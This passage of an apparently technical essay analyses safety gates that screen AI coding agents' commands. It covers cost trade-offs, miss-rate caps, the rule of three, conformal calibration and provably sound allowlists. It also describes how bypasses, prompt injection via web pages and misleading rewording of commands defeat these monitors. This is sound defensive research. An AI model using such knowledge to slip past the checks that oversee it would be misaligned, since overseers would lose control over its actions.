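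100 × (0.05 × (1 − *a*) + *a*) = 5 + 95*a*.

Biggio and colleagues also model attacks as a mixture of manipulated and ordinary malicious cases. H runs five dangerous commands if nobody uses the bypass and 24 if a fifth of attempts use it, although its code and its score on the original test stay the same.

If the reviewer stops a share *b* of the dangerous commands it receives, L runs 20 × (1 − *b*) of them. With *a* = 0, the two gates are equally safe when 20 × (1 − *b*) = 5, which gives *b* = 0.75, and L is more dangerous if the reviewer catches a smaller share. With *a* = 0.2, L is safer even if the reviewer approves everything, because it then runs 20 dangerous commands and H runs 24. The break-even catch rate is 0.75 − 4.75*a*, which reaches zero when about 16% of attempts use the bypass.

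That comparison favours L because it assumes that L's denylist still recognises 80% of dangerous commands, though a command that gets past H might get past the denylist as well. In that case L would hold 36 dangerous commands at *a* = 0.2, and its reviewer would have to catch more than a third of them for L to beat H, which is still much easier than catching three-quarters.

The comparison also generously assumes that L has no bypass of its own. If an entry on its allowlist is too broad and a fifth of attempts exploit it, 20 dangerous commands run without reaching the reviewer. L would then be only slightly better than H, even with a perfect backstop. Most of L's advantage under attack comes from an allowlist that admits nothing dangerous.

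L also costs more to run. Suppose that each review costs $1 and that each false block costs $1 of somebody's time. L holds 3,980 commands, so its reviews cost $3,980, while H's 50 false blocks cost $50. L is therefore $3,930 more expensive before counting any harm. With a perfect backstop it prevents all the incidents that H allows, so it pays for itself when the harm per incident, *C*ₘ, exceeds

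$3,930 / (5 + 95*a*).

If the backstop is imperfect, the harm from the dangerous commands that L runs also reduces L's advantage. The break-even harm becomes $3,930 / (95*a* + 20*b* − 15), provided the denominator is positive. The last column below uses an illustrative catch rate of 90%.

| Share of attempts using the bypass | Dangerous commands H runs | Catch rate at which L is as safe as H | Harm per incident at which L pays, perfect backstop | The same, 90% catch rate |
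|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 75% | $786 | $1,310 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 51% | $403 | $507 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 27.5% | $271 | $314 |
| 20% | 24 | L is always safer | $164 | $179 |

If an incident costs $500, H is cheaper in ordinary traffic, at $2,550 in total against $3,980 for L with a perfect backstop. Once a fifth of attempts use the bypass, H's total rises to $12,050 while L's is unchanged. The reviewer's quality also matters less as the bypass spreads. Lowering the reviewer's catch rate from 100% to 90% raises the break-even harm by two-thirds in the first row of the table, but by only 9% in the last.

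Fewer reviews would help L in every row. If L recognised 90% of harmless commands instead of 60%, it would hold 1,010 commands, and the break-even harm with a perfect backstop would fall to $192 in ordinary traffic and $40 at *a* = 0.2.

It is easy to get these sums wrong by measuring gains and losses from different baselines. Elkan found this error in a set of loan data that listed a cost to the bank for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position was the same in both cases. A gate's owner would make a similar mistake by counting each prevented incident as a gain for L and again as a loss for H, which would halve the break-even harm.

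### The price of a single bypass

A random miss costs *C*ₘ once, while a bypass costs *C*ₘ every time somebody uses it before the owner fixes it. Suppose that *N* dangerous attempts arrive each day, a share *a* of them use the bypass, the fix takes *T* days, and the gate would have missed a share *m* of those attempts anyway. The extra harm is

*N* × *a* × *T* × (1 − *m*) × *C*ₘ.

Suppose a gate faces 100 attempts a day and ordinarily misses 5% of them, with each miss causing $500 of harm. If a fifth of the attempts use a bypass that always works, leaving it open for 30 days adds $285,000 of harm beyond ordinary misses. Fixing it in three days reduces that to $28,500. The gate's recall, measured before anyone knew of the bypass, would be the same in both cases.

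The share *a* tends to change over time. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, notes that a flaw poses little danger while nobody knows about it, but more once someone discovers it and the news spreads. The number of attempts may grow too, because a working method attracts people who wouldn't have bothered before.

Attackers also have costs. The spammer in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues altered a message only if getting it through was worth more than the changes cost. Much of the cost of a bypass is in finding it. If the search costs $10,000 and each use brings in $100, an attacker needs more than 100 uses to make a profit, and has no financial reason to search if they expect a fix before then. Fixing bypasses quickly therefore reduces both the damage and the incentive to search for them.

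But fixes don't always last. When Dalvi and colleagues let a spam filter and a spammer take turns adapting, the two never reached a stable balance. Tactics the spammer had abandoned became useful again once the filter stopped treating them as signs of spam.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Many of the dangerous commands that a coding agent proposes may be honest mistakes, such as misreading a request, rather than commands chosen to get past the gate. If all of them were mistakes, *a* would be zero, and H would be the better choice for any owner whose incidents cost less than $786 each.

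Some evidence suggests that ordinary change does much less harm than deliberate evasion. Dalvi and colleagues trained their filters on the mailing list and tested them on a different collection of spam and emails about conferences and jobs. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on the second collection itself. The test covered only one pair of collections, but the contrast with the 481 misses is large.

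Honest mistakes can still lead to systematic misses, as with the Anthropic classifier's errors about consent. But a representative test already counts such errors in proportion to how often they occur. If one kind of mistake accounts for three of H's five misses, all three are in the 5%, and penalizing them further would count them twice. The test can't count a bypass in proportion to its future use, because people use it more after they discover that it works.

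The 5% can become inaccurate even without an attacker. An update to the agent might make it favour a form of command that the gate always misses, raising that form's share of dangerous commands from 1% to 20%. H would then run about as many dangerous commands as it does under attack. An agent can also find a bypass during ordinary work if it responds to each block by trying another form of the same command. In both cases, nobody is hiding the pattern, so the owner is more likely to find it in the logs and fix it.

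An honest agent may also carry out an attacker's plan. Someone who writes a web page can use prompt injection to influence which commands the agent proposes, and can test different wordings beforehand. Setting *a* to zero is therefore reasonable for an agent that reads only its user's own files, if those files contain nothing from strangers, but much harder to justify for one that browses the web.

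Better models can reduce this risk. According to The Decoder, prompt injection against Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An owner could reasonably use a smaller *a* for such a model. But a true success rate as high as 2% could plausibly produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, and one reliable attack method would be enough to raise the rate.

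### Cheap bypasses and infinite prices

Some bypasses deserve little weight. One that works only for an administrator who could switch the gate off anyway adds almost no danger. Another might be open to everyone but do little harm. At *a* = 0.2, H runs 20 dangerous commands through the bypass and misses four others. If each use of the bypass does less than a fifth of the harm of an ordinary miss, the four misses do more harm in total, and the owner should work on those first.

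Some misses do little harm individually. For example, Dalvi and colleagues considered a single spam message in the inbox relatively insignificant, and set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam. A spam filter with a known bypass may be a nuisance, but one that blocked every message it couldn't prove legitimate would be useless.

Treating every bypass as unacceptable, with an infinite *C*ₘ, would make the gate block any command with the slightest chance of being dangerous, because the threshold *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*ₘ) shrinks towards zero as *C*ₘ grows. Schneier supports a milder form of precaution. He thinks it will become more important to withhold a technology until it is proven secure when the potential harm is very great, such as an attacker gaining control of every power plant.

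A finite price per incident still allows a gate to be very strict, but it limits how strict the gate should be. If a review costs $1, adding a command to L's allowlist saves $1 each time the command appears. The entry is worth having if the chance that a use is dangerous, multiplied by *C*ₘ, is less than $1. At $500 per incident, the risk must be below one in 500. At $10 million, it must be below one in 10 million, which a command that only lists a folder might still meet. At an infinite price, even that command would have to go to a reviewer unless someone could prove it was never dangerous.

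## Setting recall and precision targets

A price per incident would tell an owner how strict to make a gate, but few owners know that price, and there are some outcomes they wouldn't accept at any price. They can set targets without it by making four decisions in order:

1. List the outcomes that the gate must never allow, such as sending customers' passwords outside the company.
2. For those outcomes, release the gate only if nobody knows of a bypass.
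3. For all other dangerous cases, set a cap on the miss rate.
4. Among the gates that meet the cap, choose the one with the fewest false blocks.

A gate with a known bypass for leaking passwords fails at step 2, even if its recall on dangerous cases is 99.9% and its users never complain. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar rule for approving AI systems, under which an owner can't trade a categorical prohibition for business benefit. The framework also grades how serious an outcome is before counting any safeguards, so an owner couldn't justify taking password leaks off the list by arguing that the gate usually stops them. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

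Step 2 is much milder than treating a leak as infinitely bad, because it only requires the owner to close known bypasses. Even so, the list should be short, because every entry can delay a release.

Step 3 can use a separate cap for each level of severity. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software that sorts cases into classes ranked by severity and limits, for each class, how often a case may be mistaken for something milder. An owner might allow the gate to miss up to 0.1% of commands that damage shared data and up to 5% of those that damage only the user's own project.

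### The Neyman-Pearson problem

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the Neyman-Pearson problem, named after two statisticians who solved it in 1933 for hypothesis tests. Let *M*(*g*) be the miss rate of gate *g*, *F*(*g*) its false-block rate and *c* the cap. The problem is to

minimise *F*(*g*) subject to *M*(*g*) ≤ *c*.

If the gate can hold commands, *M* should count only the dangerous commands that run unreviewed, and *F* should include the harmless commands it holds. Otherwise gate L would fail a 5% cap that gate H passes, even though L sends every miss to its backstop.

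*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is much worse than the opposite mistake. The doctor therefore limits missed cancers first, then reduces false alarms as far as that limit allows. The cost-based threshold also treats the two errors differently, but the owner has to know both costs. Cost-based methods also give no explicit guarantee that the worse error stays below a chosen level, according to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of the field.

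Suppose a gate can sort commands into four groups but can't tell the commands within a group apart.

| Group | Share of dangerous commands | Share of harmless commands |
|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 60% | 1% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 5% |
| Unclear | 9% | 24% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 70% |

The best gate blocks the groups in order of the ratio between the two columns, starting with the highest, until it meets the cap. A 10% cap requires blocking the top two groups, which blocks 6% of harmless commands. A 1% cap requires blocking the top three, which blocks 30%. For a 5% cap, the gate blocks the top two groups and a random five-ninths of the unclear commands, which blocks about 19% of harmless commands. A cap of zero requires blocking every command.

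Plotting the lowest possible false-block rate against each cap gives a frontier. Ray shows that for a single decision, no rule or combination of rules using the same information can do better than this frontier. The frontier gets steeper as the cap approaches zero. In the example, tightening the cap from 10% to 1% catches another 9% of dangerous commands but stops another 24% of harmless ones. With 100 dangerous commands in 100,000, that is about 2,660 extra false blocks for each extra dangerous command caught. The Neyman-Pearson rule meets the cap however many false blocks that takes, so an owner with even a rough idea of how much harm each kind of error does should check whether the tradeoff is sensible.

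Reducing misses can sharply increase false blocks, even when the judge (a model that scores how dangerous each command looks) ranks commands well. Ray tests the theory on an artificial judge whose scores for harmless and dangerous commands follow two overlapping bell curves, centred 2.5 standard deviations apart. The judge would score a random dangerous command above a random harmless one about 96% of the time, a probability known as the AUC or AUROC. To miss at most 5% of dangerous commands, it would have to block 20% of harmless ones. Lowering the cap on misses to 1% would raise that figure to 43%, and a 0.1% cap would raise it to 72%.

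Ray therefore recommends stating a target as a point on the frontier, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks. Some models can't reach their owner's target because their scores are too coarse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before answering and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With so few scores in between, there is little room to adjust the threshold, and limiting the guard to 1% false blocks leaves it with about a tenth of its recall.

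A gate's recall and its rate of wrongly blocked calls also depend on what counts as dangerous. Ray measured Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and so has a single operating point. On a hand-made set of tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The AgentDojo set had only 35 dangerous instructions, so the classifier's true recall there could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%, still well below 85%. Ray's explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise harmful content, which only partly overlaps with the actions an agent's policy forbids.

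### A minimum of usefulness

A gate that blocks everything meets any cap on misses. Step 4 would reject it only if a more useful gate also meets the cap. The owner therefore also needs a limit on false blocks, *F*(*g*) ≤ *u*, and should set it before seeing the results.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, show what can happen without such a limit. They tested six guards on a simulated household robot, using instructions crafted to make it cause harm. RoboSafe missed the fewest attacks, failing to intervene in 7%, and the robot caused the intended harm in 6%, compared with 48% without a guard. But RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65% unguarded. Another guard, AgentSpec, blocked 3% of safe instructions and barely affected the robot's work, but missed 80%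 of the attacks. An owner who wanted at most 10% misses and 10% false blocks couldn't have used either guard.

Counting false blocks alone can understate the damage, because one false block may ruin a long task. If each task takes 20 harmless commands and the gate has an independent 1% chance of blocking each one, 18% of tasks will have at least one false block. The usefulness target should therefore also cover the share of tasks the agent completes. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In the office-work tests, where no attack succeeded even without the gate, task success fell from 26% to 16%.

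If no gate meets both limits, moving the threshold won't help. The owner could send uncertain cases to a backstop, give the agent fewer powers or show the judge more information. Ray tested the last option with 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the trusted user or from untrusted text. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter judge that also saw the source scored the unauthorised call higher in about 97% of pairs (counting ties as half). A 3-billion-parameter judge with the same information did so in only 56%, so extra context helps only if the model can use it.

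### Precision and the base rate

A precision target means little without a base rate, unlike a target for either of the two error rates. Suppose a gate has 90% recall on dangerous cases and a false-block rate of 1%, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases, the gate blocks 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%, or roughly 11 false blocks for every correct one.

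Perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%, because there are still only 100 dangerous cases to catch. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on the performance of systems that watch computer networks for break-ins.

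To find the false-block rate that a precision target requires, an owner can rearrange the precision formula. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and target precision *P*,

*f* ≤ *br*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *b*)*P*).

If one in 1,000 cases is harmful and a gate has 90% recall, it can block at most 0.09% of harmless cases to reach 50% precision. That limit is hard to verify as well as to meet, since a gate at that limit would produce only about one false block, on average, in a sample of 1,000 harmless cases.

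Owners seldom know the base rate exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the same example, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. At a base rate of 1%, the example gate would have 48% precision. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. This raises precision without improving the detector, but it leaves all other decisions unchecked, so it only suits cases where missing an attack among them would do little harm.

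Precision also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.88, but at a base rate of 2% and a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was only 7.6%. For that figure, 27% of the harmless cases were deliberately hard to distinguish from attacks. Precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with only hard ones. A company whose staff often do unusual but legitimate things should expect precision nearer the low end.

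Precision of 8% can be acceptable if a false block wastes a few seconds and a miss could empty a bank account. Precision is most useful for predicting how much of a reviewer's time false alarms will take. It can be misleading as a main target, because a gate can achieve 100% precision by blocking only the most blatant attack.

### What a clean test can certify

Before releasing a gate, its owner needs evidence that it meets the cap on misses. Suppose the gate catches all of *n* independent dangerous cases. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

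(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The owner can then say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A 1% cap requires 299 clean cases, and a 0.1% cap about 3,000.

Smaller tests can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it is often higher than the people running them would like. Kaur calculates that a clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass that test 59% of the time. If Claude Code's classifier had blocked all 1,053 planted commands in Anthropic's test, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 0.28% for commands of that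 kind.

A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a test that allows one miss needs about 4,700 cases to certify a miss rate below 0.1%. The owner has to set the number of cases and the number of allowed misses before testing. Someone who keeps adding cases until the result meets the target will eventually certify some gates that should have failed.

The rule also assumes independent cases, but test writers often produce many variants of one idea. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides *n* by 1 + (*s* − 1)*ρ*, where *s* is the number of cases in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 cases count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Similarly, a human attacker who makes 100 attempts and learns from each one has completed one trial, because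 the attempts depend on each other.

A more serious problem arises when the test cases differ from those the gate will meet in use. A clean result on one distribution places no limit on the miss rate for another unless something links the two. Kaur found that the prompts in two public sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Harmful requests should differ from ordinary queries, so this doesn't show that the two sets differ from real attacks. Checking that directly would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

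This is why step 2 has a separate question about bypasses. Suppose a form of command that always gets past the gate makes up one in 100,000 of the dangerous commands in ordinary traffic. A random test of 3,000 dangerous commands has only a 3% chance of including it. The gate will probably pass the test despite the bypass, and its miss rate on ordinary traffic may indeed be below 0.1%.

One standard way to estimate how much a test has missed is to count the kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. If six kinds appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is roughly six in 3,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the testers check it. The bound applies to future sessions that resemble the tested ones, so it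 can help testers decide when to stop ordinary testing, but it doesn't predict how soon a determined attacker will find a new kind of failure.

### Repeated exposure

The effect of a gate's miss rate depends on how many dangerous attempts the gate will face. If misses are independent and the miss rate is *c*, the chance of at least one miss in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *c*)ᴺ. Even a miss rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts.

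When only a share *q* of commands is dangerous, Ray gives the chance over *H* commands as 1 − (1 − *qc*)ᴴ. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a million commands include about 1,000 dangerous ones. A single developer might need years to run a million commands, while a company with thousands of agents might run them in a day.

An owner can use the formula in reverse to choose the cap. Keeping the chance of any failure in 1,000 dangerous attempts to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. By the rule of three, certifying that rate would take more than 58,000 independent cases without a miss. Few owners could collect that many realistic attacks. When even one failure would be intolerable, they should therefore rely on a rule they can prove correct or on a second check.

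### Conformal calibration

The rule of three tests a gate whose threshold is already fixed. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to choose the threshold, and comes with a limit on the miss rate. Suppose that a judge gives each command a danger score and the gate blocks any command that reaches the threshold. The owner then takes these steps:

1. Collect *n* dangerous commands that the judge's developers didn't use in training.
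2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the cap *c* by *n* + 1 and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score.

With 199 examples and a 1% cap, *k* is 2. If the two lowest scores are 0.08 and 0.12, the gate blocks every command that scores 0.12 or more.

This works because the next dangerous command and the 199 examples make 200 commands in total. If the 200 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new command is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, ignoring ties. It gets past the gate only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, so the chance of a miss is 2/200, or 1%. In general, the chance is at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

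The guarantee holds for any judge, even one whose scores are poor estimates of probability. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains, for a related kind of gate, that a bad score makes the system less efficient but doesn't invalidate the limit. A judge that guesses at random can meet a 1% limit by blocking about 99% of harmless commands.

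A 1% cap needs at least 99 examples. With fewer, *k* rounds down to zero, so there is no *k*-th lowest score to use, and the method can certify only a rule that blocks everything. Ray ran into this limit with 23 judges on the AgentDojo instructions. A 5% cap needs at least 19 dangerous examples, but each calibration used only half of the 35 available, so all 23 gates blocked everything.

With a 10% cap, Ray could set the threshold only at the lowest score among the 17 or so examples. At that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1% of dangerous instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones. On the hand-made set, a different judge with the same cap missed 6% and blocked only 3% of harmless calls, because its scores separated dangerous calls from harmless ones much better. A certificate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know the false-block rate.

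The 1% is also an average over all the sets of examples the owner might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can have a higher miss rate. With exactly 99 examples, there is a 37% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 1%. Tong and colleagues found a similar problem with a simpler method, which picks the threshold that just meets the cap on the sample. They applied it to 1,000 simulated data sets with a 5% cap, and only about half of the resulting classifiers actually met the cap.

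Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank, so that the true error rate has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding the cap. For a 1% cap, this raises the minimum from 99 examples to 299. That is the same number as in the rule of three, because the threshold is then the lowest score and the gate catches all 299 examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that with fewer examples, even the most extreme score in the sample can't give this guarantee.

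The cap's denominator also matters. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal calibration to limit the expected rate of harmful actions per step for an agent that operates a phone. If an owner set a similar limit of 1% per command on traffic in which one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a gate that allowed everything would meet it. Calibrating on dangerous commands alone, as in the steps above, avoids this problem.

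To cover a whole session, Ray divides the acceptable chance of failure by the number of steps. A 10% limit over 20 steps becomes 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 dangerous examples. The owner can instead calibrate on whole sessions, using the lowest score of any dangerous command in each. Nine sessions are then enough for a 10% limit, but they must be exchangeable with future sessions, and a threshold based on so few is likely to be very strict.

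### When the certificate fails

Conformal calibration assumes that the next dangerous command resembles the calibration examples, so an attacker can defeat it by presenting a command differently. In one of Ray's tests, a judge calibrated to a 10% cap missed 4% of dangerous calls, but it missed 89% when misleading wording accompanied the same calls. In a broader test, Ray made one fixed change to the text that 11 judges saw, without changing the underlying request. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive.

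The certificate can survive if the owner knows how much an attacker can achieve. Let *δ* be the certified chance of failure over *H* steps, and *η* the most that the attacker can raise the miss rate at any threshold. The chance of failure is then at most

*δ* + *Hη*.

For a single step with a 10% cap, an attacker who can add 5 percentage points raises the limit to 15%. The owner can restore the original limit by calibrating to 5%, but this causes more false blocks. If *η* is as large as the cap, the calibration target drops to zero and the procedure blocks everything. For the eight affected judges, even one fixed change was enough to use up a 10% cap. Ray treats establishing *η* for every possible rewording as an open problem. A rule that checks only the amount of a transfer avoids the problem, because rewording the request doesn't change the amount.

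The certificate can also fail without an attacker, because a block may change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block on the first step, one stops safely, while the other may propose a new dangerous action. No number of logs recorded without a gate can be used to distinguish the two systems or predict how many blocks each will need. Calibration examples taken from such logs have the same weakness, because they include none of the commands that an agent proposes only after a refusal.

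This also happens with real agents. Ray ran the same 389 attack scenarios with and without a gate. With a strict gate that blocked most calls, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but 5 succeeded only when it was present. With a more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so most of the benefit disappeared. Counting blocked attacks in a log would not reveal the attacks that succeeded only with the gate present, so owners should compare the agent's results on the same tasks with the gate on and off.

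A gate that remembers earlier proposals can use the agent's reactions to reduce the number of harmless proposals it blocks. Ray worked out the best policies for a small artificial model in which an agent may try again once after a block. With the chance of an unsafe episode limited to 5%, a gate with a single fixed threshold blocked an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that also adjusted for which attempt it was judging blocked 0.86, and one that remembered how suspicious the first attempt looked blocked 0.55.

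## How a gate is made sound and what it wrongly rejects

Testing can show that a gate's miss rate is probably low, but not that it is zero. To show that, someone has to prove that nothing the gate allows can break the policy, which usually means building the gate in four steps:

1. State the property that every allowed input must have.
2. Parse the input exactly as the system that executes it will.
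3. Allow only structures that someone has shown to have the property.
4. Block or hold anything the gate can't parse or decide.

Suppose a gate must ensure that no command changes a file outside the project folder. The gate splits each line into programs and arguments the same way the shell will. It allows a file-listing program with read-only options, and a copying program if the destination is inside the folder. It holds everything else, including a copy whose destination depends on another program's output. Restricted loaders for AI model files follow the same steps, with data types in place of commands.

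The proof goes through the list case by case. No structure on the list can change an outside file, so a line built from them can't either, provided that no part alters what another part does. Changing folders and running git's read-only commands are each harmless alone, but together they can break that condition because, according to Anthropic's documentation, git can run scripts belonging to the folder it starts in. Claude Code therefore asks before running the two together, although it would run either one alone without asking.

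In a sound gate, allow rules should err toward matching too little, and deny rules toward matching too much. Claude Code applies this principle to environment variables, which are settings that a user can place in front of a command. A deny rule still matches when any variable precedes the command, while an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few known to be safe.

### Over-approximation

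A gate usually can't work out exactly what an input will do, so it estimates a larger set of effects the input might have. Let *R*(*x*) be the effects that input *x* can really have, *G*(*x*) the gate's estimate of them, and *B* the effects that the policy bans. The gate allows *x* only if *G*(*x*) and *B* have nothing in common. If *G*(*x*) always contains all of *R*(*x*), the gate is sound, because any banned effect that *x* can have is also in *G*(*x*) and the gate blocks *x*. Computer scientists call such an estimate an over-approximation. The gate wrongly blocks *x* when *G*(*x*) contains a banned effect but *R*(*x*) contains none.

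For example, a folder contains two files, notes.txt and plan.txt, and an agent wants to run a search program on every name that matches a wildcard. The shell will replace the wildcard with the two names, and the program will search those files. But the command's text doesn't include the names, so Claude Code has to allow for any name, including one that the program would read as an option to delete. In Manual mode, it holds the command. It lets the same wildcard through for a program whose options all only read.

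Looking in the folder first would avoid this false block, but then the gate would be sound only if nobody could add a file between the check and the search.

### Which policies a gate can enforce exactly

A gate that over-approximates is sound but not transparent, since it stops some harmless inputs. Ray's enforceability theorem identifies the policies for which a gate can be both. It covers gates that decide before each action and policies that permit at least one course of action. Such a gate can stop every violation and nothing else if and only if two conditions hold:

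- Every violation becomes final at some particular action, after which nothing can put it right.
- The gate can store enough about past actions to recognise that action when the agent proposes it.

If both hold, the gate keeps its record up to date and refuses exactly the actions that would complete a violation. Refusing is always safe, because doing nothing never completes a violation.

The first condition is necessary because some policies can be violated only by an endless sequence. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Suppose an agent makes a payment and never confirms it. The gate can never determine that the rule is broken, because a confirmation might still come. It can't call the payment back, and blocking the payment in the first place would also stop an agent that was about to confirm. The edit automata that Ligatti and colleagues studied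 can enforce the rule by holding the payment back and releasing it together with the confirmation.

The theorem also assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every yes-or-no question in the policy. Suppose Ray's cap on daily transfers to one recipient is $500. If the recipient has already received $450 that day, the gate allows a transfer of $50 but blocks one of $51. Arithmetic guarantees the correct answer for every amount, including untested ones.

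Even this gate relies on a trusted clock for the date and on a correct record of who received what. If it counts by account number, a person with two accounts can receive up to twice the cap, which may not be what the owner intended.

No calculation of this kind can enforce Ray's ban on emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. The same date may be someone's birthday in one message and the date of a battle in another, and a sentence without a name may still identify a colleague to anyone who knows the office. A programmer can list the usual formats of phone and card numbers, but such a denylist misses private data in any other form. If a language model is the judge, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the model is never wrong. The owner could lower the model's threshold for blocking to try to catch everything, but could not prove that this worked without blocking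 every email.

The owner can enforce a stricter rule. A gate can check exactly whether an address is on the list, so one that blocks all email to unlisted addresses is sound for the original policy. But it also blocks every harmless message to an unlisted address. Allowing a few fixed messages with no free text would reduce these wrong rejections, as long as someone had checked each message beforehand.

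### Exact checks on an airline's bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how exact checks affect an agent on a simulated airline service desk. The desk's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. The main agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. In 78% of its failures, the agent left the booking database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

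The researchers added four gates, each a short program that reads the database and either allows a change or rejects it with a reason. One of them checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip before it allows a cancellation. With the gates, the agent's success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, as its average chance of completing a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

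By contrast, Ray's gate with a small language model as its judge lowered task success. The two experiments used different tests, but a plausible reason for the gap is that on the airline desk, a forbidden change usually ruins the task as well as breaking the policy, so a gate that blocks only forbidden changes helps with both. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate checks the booking rather than the customer's account of it. No setup without gates succeeded more than once in 16 attempts.

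An exact check can still be wrong. In the audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were, a precision of 5%. The baggage gate's program always gave the same answer for the same input, but its rule didn't match the airline's.

Reddy and colleagues also made the gates fail open when they crash, to avoid false blocks caused by programming errors. Even if the cancellation rule is exactly right, its gate is therefore sound only if it never crashes on a forbidden request. A block also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted alternative. In one task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

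### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux uses a sound construction on inputs far more complicated than booking requests. Its eBPF system lets administrators run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. An error there can crash the whole machine. A component called the verifier examines every path through a program, and the kernel loads it only if the verifier can show that the program stays within its own memory and eventually stops.

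Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has 800 bytes of memory to fill. It writes a first record of *s* bytes, where *s* is between 0 and 800, and then a second record in the space that remains, which is 800 − *s* bytes. The second record ends at byte

*s* + (800 − *s*) = 800

at the latest, so it always fits. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number. It knows that the second record starts somewhere from 0 to 800 and that its length is somewhere from 0 to 800. Adding the two ranges gives an end point anywhere from 0 to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. It has lost track of the fact that a later start always means a shorter record.

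Developers then have to rewrite a correct program until it passes. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 such changes in the histories of popular eBPF projects and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. The table also includes two similar cases from research projects.

| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
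| Steered the compiler towards output that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rearranged code so that the verifier could follow it | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
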